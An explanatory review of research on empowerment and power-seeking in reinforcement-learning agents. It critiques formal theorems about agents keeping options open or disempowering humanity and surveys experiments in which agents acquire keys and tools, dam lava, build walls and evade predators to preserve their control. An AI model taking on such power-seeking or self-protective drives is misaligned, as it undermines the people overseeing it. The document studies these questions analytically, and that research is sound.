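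In the eight-state world, the solid has eight corners, one for settling in each state. With γ = 0.9, the best skill learner uses all eight corners and chooses a pit skill 31% of the time, as before. Agents with independent uniform rewards and the same discounting would enter a pit about 30% of the time. With enough skills, then, the skill learner behaves much like a population of agents with random tasks.

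The resemblance disappears if the agent may learn only two skills. The highest possible score is then 0.9 bits, and every pair that reaches it includes at least one skill that ends in a pit, even though about 70% of random tasks favour staying out of the pits. The best pair that avoids the pits uses two different rooms and scores 0.81, because both skills have to pass through the hall. The theorem remains true, but its conclusion doesn't carry over to agents whose training selects goals that are far apart.

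Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase right away, because breaking it removes options. That may be right for most tasks, but a skill learner can score just as well with a skill that breaks the vase. In Ji and colleagues' theory, a guarantee about adapting to later rewards can similarly fail when the distribution of rewards is lopsided.

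### Deriving power-seeking from a drive for control

Hayashi and Takahashi do without counting reward functions. They argue that an ideal learner already has a drive for control, so that power-seeking can arise directly from it. Their starting point is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment. Self-AIXI, the variant they study, predicts its own actions using a mixture of policies, ζ, and improves the mixture with experience until it matches the optimal policy π*. They define *variational empowerment*, an estimate of the agent's empowerment, and derive

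variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ),

where the divergence D is zero if the mixture matches the optimal policy and positive otherwise. Learning shrinks D, so variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that as the agent improves its policy, it finds strategies that give it more control and flexibility.

The equation doesn't support that conclusion, because shrinking D brings the estimate closer to the agent's true empowerment without changing that empowerment. Suppose an agent at the start of the eight-state world has 3 bits of empowerment and a total divergence of 1 bit, so the estimate is 2 bits. If learning then removes the divergence, the estimate rises to 3 bits, but the agent is still in the same state and has as many options as before.

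Learning can even take the agent to a state with less control. Suppose its task gives the most reward in pit A. The optimal policy is then to walk into the pit. The mixture improves in just the way the paper describes, learning to match that policy, and D falls to zero. The agent's empowerment also falls to zero, because it has no control in the pit.

Another difficulty is that empowerment takes a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, whereas D compares the mixture with the policy that is best for the task. In a deterministic world, an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state sends no information through its actions, however accurately the agent predicts them. The empowerment in the equation is therefore what the agent could achieve by acting differently, and the equation does not make it do so.

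Hayashi and Takahashi also say that maximising reward often requires reaching states where the agent can keep or expand its control. That is plausible, but it repeats the instrumental convergence argument, and whether it holds depends on the task. The divergence term also vanishes as learning finishes, so a fully trained Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI at its task and has no extra drive for control. Their conclusion does hold for an agent whose reward includes the potential empowerment of its current state, but only because the designer put that preference in the reward.

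### Which objections survive

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists five objections to using the theorems to argue that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. This is a much stronger claim than that agents keep their options open. The 2026 paper adds an objection about rearranged values. Some of these objections have much less force against an agent whose objective is control.

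The new objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with rearranged values reveals little about its behaviour. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think it was luck that he ended up with those preferences and not the reverse. The objection doesn't apply to an empowerment-maximising agent, because the argument that it avoids the pits never relied on rearranging its values. In a skill learner, the rearranged goals actually exist together as skills. This answers the objection but also undermines the conclusion that the agent avoids the pits, because some of those skills head for them.

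Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, and that they model agents without moral understanding, although existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements. With task-agnostic training, we know what the designers chose, and a simulated robot trained only on this objective has had no exposure to moral judgements.

The more interesting objection is that, if the counting argument held, the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between freely but never leave. By the counting argument, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. Defenders of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states much alike, but then they could no longer rely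 on counting states to show that agents avoid shutdown.

Dreamland would not draw in every agent. Suppose a 16-room Dreamland opens off the start of the eight-state world, making 24 states in total. As discounting vanishes, the best state is inside Dreamland for two thirds of random reward functions, so most agents with ordinary tasks go in. A skill learner with 24 skills and a two-step horizon uses 16 of them to enter Dreamland. An empowerment-maximising agent with the same horizon stays at the start because it can reach all 24 states from there (4.58 bits of empowerment), but only 16 from inside Dreamland (4 bits). With a one-step horizon, it would go in, because it would have five options at the start and 16 inside.

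Entering Dreamland is also irreversible and lowers the agent's POWER from 24/25 to 16/17, yet it is the best move for most reward functions. A tendency to end up where there are more final states therefore does not always keep options open.

Thorstad's broader point about fixes still applies, since a designer can shorten the agent's horizon or not train it to maximise empowerment. The objection that the theorems are about the wrong thing also still applies, because avoiding a pit or a shutdown state is very different from disempowering humanity. In the eight-state world, the empowerment-maximising agent seeks only to stand in a hall. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

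Thorstad also objects that the theorems treat an agent as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning to describe. A network can learn to pursue something other than what training rewards. This applies equally to agents trained for control, because a capable network can score well on a control objective without having control as its own goal.

### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

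Tarsney defends a more modest thesis, without assuming that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney's agent has a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, and it chooses between branches of a decision tree. Each branch offers a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one branch offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch extends the other's set in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent will choose it with probability 1, and will even run some risk to get it. If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller, but not always more likely.

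Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent veto any one of them and leaves the other two equally likely. Another lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 60% and leaves 20% for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it one of them instead of giving it an 80% chance, while an agent that likes only one prefers the boost, which gives it a 60% chance of that outcome instead of 50%.

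Empowerment provides a complete ranking. The veto is worth 0.58 bits and the boost 0.21, so an empowerment-maximising agent always takes the veto. Tarsney's result therefore doesn't make this agent hard to predict, but it shows that seeking control for its own sake can differ from what would serve an ordinary goal.

Tarsney expects the argument to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the eight-state world, an agent in any state outside the pits has this kind of power over where it ends up. Skill learners and agents with random tasks use that power to settle somewhere, sometimes in a pit, while the empowerment-maximising agent keeps it.

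None of these results establishes whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER also disempower others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone suggests. Each of them then has absolute power over the order. If they instead want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

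## Exact calculations in small worlds: central states, keys and doorways

In a small enough world, researchers can compute the potential empowerment of every state without the errors that training a network introduces, and see where an empowerment-maximising agent would go.

### Counting outcomes and allowing for noise

In a deterministic world, the result is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. In one example, a one-cell doorway joins a corner of one nine-cell room to a corner of another. At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put.

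| Steps ahead | Cells reachable from the centre of a room | Cells reachable from the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 13 | 19 |
| 10 | 19 | 19 |

An agent that looks one or two steps ahead does best in the middle of a room, while one that looks three to five steps ahead does best in the doorway. With ten steps, an agent can reach all 19 cells from anywhere, so it has no reason to prefer any position.

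In a noisy world, two actions may lead to overlapping sets of outcomes, and counting no longer works. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding the capacity of a channel:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability, and work out how often each outcome would occur on average.
2. For each sequence, measure how much its own outcomes differ from that average. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprise, in bits, of an observer who expects the average and sees this sequence's outcomes instead.
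3. Multiply the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat with the new probabilities until the average divergence stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

Jung and colleagues give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent uses all 100 equally often, the result carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the action. One round of the algorithm raises the probability of the one action with a different result from 1% to 50%. The information then rises to 1 bit, which corresponds to a choice between two distinct results.

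The other small example has two actions and three states, one of them absorbing. Looking one step ahead, the second state is best, with the equivalent of 2 distinct choices against 1.71 in the first. Looking two steps ahead, the first state is better, with 2.17 against 2, and it remains slightly better up to five steps. The absorbing state counts as a single choice, or zero bits, at every horizon. Here too, the agent's avoidance of the absorbing state is much more robust than its preference between the other two.

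### Boxes, graphs and a taxi

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) summarises earlier grid-world results from its authors and others. In mazes, the areas that empowerment picked out closely matched those favoured by hand-chosen measures of a good position. Empowerment also attracted agents to objects they could move. In an empty grid, empowerment grows slowly as the horizon lengthens, but it jumps once a movable object comes within reach.

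Whether a nearby box raises an agent's empowerment depends on whether the agent can push the box and sense where it is. In an open grid, an agent that can move or stay put at each step can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives it an empowerment of 3.7 bits. Next to a box it can push, it can reach 16 combinations of its own position and the box's, which raises its empowerment to 4 bits. If it senses only its own position, the count stays at 13 and the box makes no difference. If the box can't be moved, the count falls to 11, so the agent has more empowerment away from the box.

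A count over a few steps is local, so it need not reflect a state's position in the whole world. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv examined this in 2008 by comparing empowerment with measures of centrality in graphs, such as closeness centrality, which is high for a point with a short average distance to all the others. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* reports that local empowerment did reflect global centrality in some typical kinds of graph. These early comparisons were correlations in simple examples and, as Ji and colleagues point out, established no formal link.

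Jung and colleagues also computed empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to another, and 20% of the time the taxi moves at random. Calculated over three steps, empowerment is high in the centre and low in the corners. It also rises near a waiting passenger, and near the destination once the passenger is in the car, because picking up or dropping off gives the taxi another way to affect the world. The values range from the equivalent of about 5 distinct outcomes to about 16.

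These are the places the taxi would need to visit to do its job, although it was not rewarded for doing it. The destination is attractive partly because the simulation ends the episode after a delivery and moves the taxi straight back to the centre of the grid, which counts as one more outcome the taxi can bring about.

### Poles, pendulums and a crouching robot

Klyubin and colleagues applied the same calculation to a pole hinged to a cart. The agent pushes the cart left or right, and its empowerment is the information that ten pushes can send to the pole's final angle. They computed this from all 1,024 possible sequences. Once the pole leans past a critical angle, no sequence can stop it from falling and empowerment drops to zero. At each step, their agent chose the push that led to the state with higher empowerment. This kept the pole balanced, although the agent was not instructed to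 balance it and did not plan beyond the next few pushes.

Empowerment is 0.07 bits higher when the pole leans to one side while swinging back towards vertical than when it is upright. The agent can't reach that state by its own actions, so it balances the pole instead. Knowing which state has the most empowerment is therefore not enough to predict where an agent will end up.

Jung and colleagues used a pendulum that starts out hanging down, with a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Their agent swung it back and forth to build up energy, raised it, and kept it balanced, moving it almost exactly as a controller optimised explicitly for this task did. Their agents also kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles and brought a two-jointed gymnast into a handstand, though one of the gymnast's three available actions was a balancing controller designed for the handstand.

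These results required tuning. In a continuous world without noise, every action sequence leads to a slightly different state, so empowerment is at its maximum almost everywhere. Jung and colleagues therefore add artificial noise to blur similar outcomes together. Too little noise leaves every state near the maximum, and too much makes all actions look alike. They set the noise and the horizon by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour in each task. The experiments therefore show that the agent balances the pendulum under some reasonable setting, but not that it would do so with every sensible horizon.

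The most controllable position can be an unexpected one. In *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) dropped a simulated one-legged hopper on the ground and let it act only to increase an approximation of its empowerment. It recovered from the fall and then stayed in a crouch, which was more controllable than standing up straight.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

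The agents so far could move only themselves, a box or a passenger. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, the agent can also dig up earth, carry one block at a time, and place or destroy it. With twelve actions and a horizon of fifteen steps, there are about 15 quadrillion action sequences, so the researchers tried 1,000 random ones for each state and counted the different locations where they ended. If one random sequence in a thousand leads to a location, this method has a 63% chance of finding it. The agent therefore tends to favour options that many sequences lead to.

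The researchers gave the same rule to agents with three kinds of body in a world three cells wide, three deep and eight high:

- *An agent that can climb one block* dug down and used the earth to build a staircase. The number of places it could reach rose until about turn 700, after which it mostly stayed at the top.
- *A flying agent* had no use for earth. It dug out the middle of the ground and destroyed the blocks.
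- *An agent that can't climb* usually stayed where it was, since it could never get back out of a hole. The places below still counted towards its empowerment, because it could have dug down to them, just as the pits count for an agent that never enters them.

Of the agents in these early studies, the climber comes closest to acquiring resources, because it collects material that extends its reach. The flyer permanently destroys the same material. Its objective does not discourage this, because the researchers counted only the agent's location, not the arrangement of the blocks. If they had counted the arrangement, each block would have been something for the agent to control. Each agent also reshaped the world to suit its own body, and the climber's finished world offered less empowerment to the other two.

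In another test, a stream of lava cut the world in two, and an agent died if it came next to the lava. Nearly all the agents immediately carried a block over and bridged the stream, because each step in doing so raised the number of places they could reach. When the lava instead spread slowly from a corner, the agents did nothing until it began to restrict their movement at around turn 10, because agents of this kind protect their options only against threats within their horizon. Some then ended up on an island in the lava, some dug tunnels, and some stopped the flow with a dam and a trench.

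### The radius of what an agent can reach

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues set out to prove the connection between empowerment and centrality that the early studies had observed. Their Theorem 4.1 is about the solid formed, for each start state, by all the state occupancies an agent can achieve from there.

Imagine an observer who has to forecast how the agent will divide its time between states, without knowing which policy it will follow. The agent then picks the policy that makes the forecast look worst, as measured by KL divergence. The observer's best forecast is the one that keeps this worst case as small as possible. In geometrical terms, that forecast is the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the whole solid, and the worst case is the ball's radius. The theorem states that this radius is the potential empowerment:

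E_pot(s₀) = min_q max_p D(p ‖ q),

where q is the forecast, p is any occupancy the agent can achieve from s₀, and D is the KL divergence. The best skills all lie on the surface of the ball.

Suppose an agent can spend all its time either on the left or on the right. A forecast of half and half is off by 1 bit whichever it does, while a forecast of 90% left would be off by 3.3 bits if the agent went right. The even forecast has the smallest worst-case error, so the radius is 1 bit. An agent in a pit can achieve only one occupancy, so its solid is a single point with a radius of zero. The ball is only an analogy, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can change when p and q are swapped.

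Ji and colleagues conclude that an empowerment-maximising agent will seek central states. By "central" they mean having a large radius, and the agent's reward is the radius, so the conclusion is true almost by definition. The theorem does not show whether people would also recognise these states as junctions or positions of influence. That depends on the world, and Ji and colleagues investigate it with grids.

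The calculation in those grids is nearly exact. The solid for a grid with 25 cells and five actions could have as many as 5²⁵ corners, or about 300 quadrillion, so Ji and colleagues sample corners for a plain five-by-five grid. For each start state, they draw 500 random reward functions and find the best policy for each function, which always lies at a corner. They then work out how often to use each policy. Missing a corner can only make the answer too low, so the values are lower bounds. The middle cell has the highest value.

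### Time saved by committing to a skill

Lemma 4.2 expresses the same quantity in terms of time. The agent repeatedly starts from the same state, runs a skill until a random stopping time, and checks whether it has ended in a particular target state. It can either draw a new random skill for each attempt or use one fixed skill every time. Potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of attempts needed with random skills, minus the logarithm of the number needed with the fixed skill, averaged over skills and the states they end in.

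In the world with eight absorbing states, for example, potential empowerment is 2.7 bits at γ = 0.9. An agent that draws its skill at random needs 8.9 attempts on average to end in a given absorbing state, while one that commits to the right skill needs 1.1. This eightfold reduction equals 3 bits. In a tenth of cases, the process stops before the agent has left the start, and committing to a skill makes no difference. The average is therefore 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits.

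The time saved is measured in whole attempts, not steps. It is time saved in reaching *any* outcome, and all eight outcomes in this example are irreversible. The lemma gives a good intuition for why doorways matter, since a skill that goes left and a skill that goes right soon lead to different places. But the equation holds for every state in every discrete world, so it doesn't prove on its own that doorways score highest.

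### The key and the doorway

In one of Ji and colleagues' grids, the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, with a key four cells away at the top. Without the key, it can't enter the shaded areas. The middle of the room is halfway between the start and the key, so an agent whose only goal was to reach the middle could stop there. The empowerment-maximising agent continues to the top, picks up the key, and returns to the middle.

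This is a clear but easy case of an agent acquiring something only because it provides more options. Taking the key requires only a few steps, and the agent can put it back where it found it, so taking it closes off no options. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent would use up a key that works only once, or take one that another agent needs.

Two further grids, both eight by eight, each have a wall with an opening. The opening is in the centre in one grid and in a corner in the other. Ji and colleagues compared γ = 0.5, where the process stops after one step on average, with γ = 0.95, where it stops after 19.

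| Position of the opening | Highest empowerment at γ = 0.5 | Highest empowerment at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | The opening | The opening |
| Corner | The middle of each side | The opening |

The peak moves only in the grid with the corner opening, where it shifts from the middle of each side to the doorway, as in the count for the two small rooms. A related measure, in which the agent keeps drawing new skills along one trajectory, is also high at both openings.

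If an agent can get from every cell to every other, a doorway's advantage for each moment spent there eventually shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens. As γ approaches 1, the agent has time to settle anywhere, wherever it starts, so the potential empowerment of every cell approaches the same value, the logarithm of the number of cells. A state the agent can't leave still has zero potential empowerment.

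The agent learned its route to the key through Q-learning, a method in which it tries out actions and keeps a table of how good each one is in each state. But its reward was the empowerment of each state, which Ji and colleagues had already computed from the known rules of the grid. Most of the agents that balanced poles and built bridges also had a correct model of their world. The exception is a second pendulum experiment by Jung and colleagues, in which the agent began with no knowledge of its world, learned from experience to predict the effects of its actions, and calculated empowerment from those predictions. But a pendulum's state is only two numbers, an angle and a speed, and estimating empowerment from experience is much harder in a large environment.

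### Reliable outcomes and tiny differences

Noise can make an empowerment-maximising agent prefer a few reliable options to a larger number of uncertain ones. Ji and colleagues compare a state that leads to either of two destinations with certainty and a state that leads to three, where the agent reaches the one it aims for 77% of the time and each of the others 12% of the time. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second only 0.57, so the agent would choose the first, even though the second is better on average when the destinations' rewards are random.

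The measure also doesn't account for how large the differences between outcomes are. Ji and colleagues prove that any number of perfectly distinguishable outcomes can fit into an arbitrarily small region of a continuous world. Empowerment there can be arbitrarily high, even though any reward that varies smoothly is nearly the same for all the outcomes. For example, an agent prefers a dial with 1,000 settings it can tell apart, which offers 10 bits of control, to a hall with 100 doors, which offers 6.6. If its sensors don't register the dial's setting, the dial offers zero bits and the agent goes to the hall instead.

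## Experiments with agents trained to maximise empowerment

In a large world, nobody can calculate empowerment exactly. If an agent sees a 20-by-20 image in which every pixel is black or white, there are about 10¹²⁰ possible images, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would have to go through all of them. Since 2015, researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from experience and rewarded agents for reaching states where the estimate is high.

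### Keys, lava and a predator

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) introduced VIM, a method that estimates empowerment instead of calculating it exactly. One network proposes sequences of five actions. Another receives the images from before and after each sequence and predicts the actions between them. If the proposals vary a lot and the predictions are still accurate, the score is high and the agent has a lot of control in that state. The average score is a lower bound on the true empowerment, for the same reason that DIAYN's reward is a lower bound on the mutual information of its skills. The program also learns to predict this score directly from the image, so it doesn't have to repeat the search in every state.

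Mohamed and Rezende first tried VIM in worlds with at most 400 states, where they could compute empowerment exactly. The estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, such as the middle of a room or the area near a door. In a world with two rooms, the correlation between the estimates and the exact values was 1.00.

At every step, an agent chose the action expected to lead to the highest estimated empowerment. In a world with a locked door and a key, the estimates were highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then around the door. In a maze that was slowly filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor, which kept the lava out. In a third world, a rolling ball learned to escape from a predator, although being caught only moved the ball to a random place and did not kill it. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*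 (2019) explains the escape as an implicit effect of maximising empowerment, since the prey loses control over what happens next if it is caught.

The agents in these worlds acquired a tool, protected themselves and avoided capture, and in the grid worlds they worked from images alone. But they looked only five steps ahead. As the survey also points out, the experiments used planning methods, which require a model of what each action will do. The agents therefore didn't have to discover how their worlds worked.

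### Why the early methods stayed small

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, did without the guessing network. Their method, LatentGCE, learns a simplified description of the world in which the outcome equals a matrix times the action sequence, plus random noise. The matrix differs from state to state. Its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the actions can push the outcome in each independent direction, and a standard formula turns them into empowerment:

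E(s) = max ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + σᵢpᵢ),

where pᵢ is the effort the agent spends on direction i and the total effort has a fixed limit. Suppose the limit is 2, and a ball in the middle of a box responds with strength 3 in each of two directions. The best plan splits the effort evenly and gives 2 bits. If a wall stops the ball from responding in one of the directions, all the effort goes into the other, and the empowerment is 1.4 bits.

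VIM and LatentGCE both learned to keep a ball near the middle of a box, but only LatentGCE consistently balanced a pendulum upright. VIM's empowerment estimate for the upright position wasn't even high. LatentGCE also kept a simulated hopper standing, whereas Chung and colleagues' hopper crouched. Zhao and colleagues also used the scores of two skill-learning methods, one of them DIAYN, to map empowerment. The maps were correct for the ball in the box but incorrect for more complicated systems.

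Neither VIM nor LatentGCE worked in much larger worlds. Both measure open-loop empowerment, so they have to work with whole sequences of actions. With 17 actions, there are about 1.4 million sequences of five steps and about 10¹²³ sequences of a hundred. LatentGCE also needs data on many different sequences in places where empowerment is high, which an untrained agent seldom reaches. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) mentions that, more generally, a reliable lower bound on mutual information that assumes nothing about the data needs exponentially many samples.

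In 2019, Leibfried and colleagues applied empowerment to larger simulated robots, but they calculated it only one step ahead and combined it with a task reward. Their robots did better than those trained with other methods early in training and about as well at the end. Because the robots were also rewarded for the task, these results don't show how an agent trained only for control would behave.

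### Using skills to measure a place

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, published in October 2026, Ji and colleagues start from the observation that skill learners already do half the work. If an agent can execute many distinguishable skills from a state, that state must have high potential empowerment. So a skill learner can serve as a measuring instrument, and a second policy can learn to go where the measurement is high. They call the method SEE, for Skills Estimate Empowerment. It trains two policies, which I will call here the positioning policy and the skill policy, in a loop:

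1. The positioning policy acts for the first 100 steps of an episode, and the program records the state where it stops.
2. The program draws a random skill code. The skill policy follows that code for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps for the robots and up to 900 in the game Crafter.
3. A classifier looks at an earlier state and a later one, and learns to pick the code in use out of a large batch of other codes.
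4. The skill policy trains on a reward that is high when the classifier recognises its code.
5. For each state the positioning policy has visited, the program forecasts how well eight random skills would score if they started there, and averages the forecasts.
6. The positioning policy trains with that average as its reward.

The positioning policy is the agent that maximises empowerment. The skill policy is an ordinary skill learner, except that its start state changes as the positioning policy improves.

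Step 5 relies on a chain of two inequalities. The value of skill z from state s₀ is the discounted average of its classifier scores,

V(s₀, z) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ log [q(z | s₀, sₜ₊₁) / p(z)],

averaged over the ways the episode could go. Averaging again over all skills gives

average of V(s₀, z) ≤ E_eff(π, s₀) ≤ E_pot(s₀).

The first inequality allows for an imperfect classifier and the second for imperfect skills. Suppose an agent in a hall with four rooms has four equally likely skills, ignoring the time spent walking. Perfect skills would each lead to a different room, so the potential empowerment is 2 bits. If two skills lead to the first room and the other two to the second, the final room only narrows the code down to two possibilities, and the effective empowerment is 1 bit. Suppose the classifier is also poorly trained, and gives a probability of 0.4 to each of the two codes that fit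 and 0.1 to each of the others. The program would then record an average score of log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.68 bits, although the potential empowerment is 2 bits.

A state can therefore score low because it offers few options or because the agent hasn't yet learned to use them. Early in training, these two causes are hard to tell apart, and the positioning policy will tend to go where the agent's existing skills already work. Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between a perfect classifier and better skills can only raise the mutual information, but they note that the proof's assumptions fail when neural networks are used as approximations. The networks that predict the scores can also overestimate them, in which case the estimate isn't a lower bound. In the robot experiments, the program reduces the data it needs by relabelling old episodes with the skill codes that would have suited them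 best, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces bias and makes some skills collapse into each other.

### An ant, a ball and three cubes

Ji and colleagues trained SEE on three tasks with simulated robots and compared it with their own versions of VIM and LatentGCE, since neither method had complete public code. These versions reproduced the earlier results on the pendulum and the ball in a box. They trained SEE and LatentGCE five times each and VIM three times, using different random seeds, and tested every trained agent in 128 randomised environments.

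| World | What counts as control | SEE | VIM and LatentGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 numbers that describe the ant and the ball | Walks to the centre of the arena and stays there | Barely move |
| AntSoccer | The ball's two coordinates | Walks to the ball | Do not reliably reach the ball |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | Moves its gripper behind the cubes and stays there | Disturb the cubes but do not stay near them |

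The skills then moved the ant away from the centre of the arena in different directions, kicked the ball to different places from beside it, and knocked the cubes apart from behind. When LatentGCE's ant did reach the ball, it tended to kick it into a corner, where an agent has less control over the ball.

These are the first experiments in which learning agents of this size move to central or useful positions for the sake of control alone, as the theory of central states predicts. The failure of the older methods is less informative, because a careful specialist might get better results from either one. VIM was unstable from the start of training, so Ji and colleagues gave it sequences of only 30 actions.

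The estimated empowerment rose over the 100 steps of the positioning policy and fell after the switch to a skill. Ji and colleagues describe the agent as accruing power and then spending it. This is close to a direct observation of the difference between holding options and exercising control, although the traces come from one seed with four skills per world. The fall is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the skills start from a place that the positioning policy chose for its high estimate, and almost any movement from there would lower the estimate. The traces show that the skills don't protect the agent's options, but not what the skills would do from a poor starting position.

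### Crafter

The fourth world is Crafter, which *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced as a test of many abilities at once. It resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights zombies and skeletons. Some of its 22 achievements depend on others. Collecting coal, for example, requires a wooden pickaxe. Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a fast version in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers at each step and chooses among 17 actions.

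SEE never received the game's rewards, yet after about a billion steps of training it consistently unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. Its estimated empowerment, averaged over five seeds, rose at the same time. *Learning Achievement Structure for Structured Exploration in Domains with Sparse Reward* (2023) lists four achievements as hard, two of which involve iron tools, and classes the rest as within reach of a standard learning algorithm. An agent that unlocks seven or eight has thus mastered the early stages but is far from finishing the game.

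The best earlier agent without a task, from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), reached about 5.5 achievements. It is rewarded for actions after which its future is hard to predict. Ji and colleagues describe the amount of training as the same for both agents, but SEE also starts extra skills from copies of the game in progress, which adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count. A physical robot could not do this, because its surroundings can't be copied the way a simulated game can.

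An earlier agent, trained to seek unpredictability rather than control, also gathers materials and makes tools in Crafter. The same method taught a simulated humanoid to escape a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which none of the rival methods discovered. Someone who saw only the behaviour might describe either agent as seeking freedom or resources. Gathering and tool-making in Crafter are therefore consistent with a drive for control, but they don't establish one.

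The count of 7 to 8 covers both phases of SEE, but only the first phase shows what an agent does when it is trying to reach a state with many options. In the first phase of one episode that Ji and colleagues describe in detail, the positioning policy only collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. The skills that branched off from there did the rest, including making a pickaxe, collecting stone, building a furnace, planting a sapling and defeating an enemy.

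Ji and colleagues also report that, early in training, the agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables at night, when enemies appear. They interpret this as building a house for defence. They show one example from one seed and one selected episode from each of the other four, so the behaviour arises in every run, but they don't report how often. The walls could also be a side effect of learning skills that are easy to tell apart. In this experiment the agent's control covers only what it carries, and placing a table uses up wood, so a skill that keeps placing tables is easy to distinguish from one that saves wood. The tables necessarily end up near the agent. Comparing how often the agent builds such walls with and without enemies would help test the two explanations.

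The evidence on survival is somewhat better. The agent learned to dodge and kill enemies, although its health does not count towards its measured control, so staying alive helps it only by letting it keep changing what it carries. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent that received one point for every step it stayed alive, and it learned survival skills but no complex crafting. They give no numbers for this comparison, but it suggests that crafting isn't just a by-product of staying alive. It can't show whether staying alive is a by-product of crafting because, as with DIAYN, a positive reward at every step is enough to make an agent avoid dying.

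### Training the two policies apart

The comparisons omit standard skill learners because they have no policy for moving to good positions. The nearest substitute is a version of SEE that never switches between its two policies within an episode. It runs the positioning policy in a quarter of the episodes and the skill policy in the rest, always from the same start state. Everything else stays the same, and each world had three seeds.

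The skill policy still learned meaningful skills from its starting point. But the positioning policy no longer reached the centre of the arena in Ant, did not consistently reach the cubes in BuilderBench, and collected few achievements in Crafter. Practising control from one place evidently didn't teach the agent which other places offer control.

This supports the view that skill learning alone does not produce option-seeking, but the test is indirect. The agent was still rewarded for high estimates, but its estimates were poor in the places it visited because it had not trained skills there. A direct test would train an ordinary skill learner, start it from many states and measure whether its skills tend to end in places with higher potential empowerment than where they began. Experiments on irreversible states provide other evidence for environments where ordinary skill learners can fall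 into traps.

### The choice of variables

The two ant experiments use the same robot and arena. The ant went to the centre and did not need the ball when the classifier used all 42 numbers, but went to the ball when the classifier used only the ball's position. The ant in the second experiment also started most of the way to the ball, but the main change was the designers' choice of inputs to the classifier. Both ants maximise the same quantity, although an onlooker might say that one valued open space and the other valued possessions.

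In Crafter, the classifier receives only the inventory, twelve numbers that record the agent's materials and tools. The policies also receive everything else. Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the classifier's input because an agent with full control over its health would have a skill for lowering it. This sensible precaution shows that they expected the plain objective to produce self-harming skills.

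The precaution makes the headline result harder to interpret. If control means being able to change what it carries, the agent can hardly gain any without gathering things. It still had to discover how, which is an achievement in a game where making a pickaxe takes several steps. But the experiment doesn't establish that an agent with a general drive for control would gather resources. If the designers had measured only control over the agent's position, I expect it would have walked to open ground and ignored the trees, much as the first ant ignored the ball.

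Designers might avoid the choice by letting the agent work out what matters. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) uses empowerment to learn which features of the world an agent can influence, and discards the rest. That would remove clouds and flickering lights from the list but keep health, which the agent can control.

### High scores without much control

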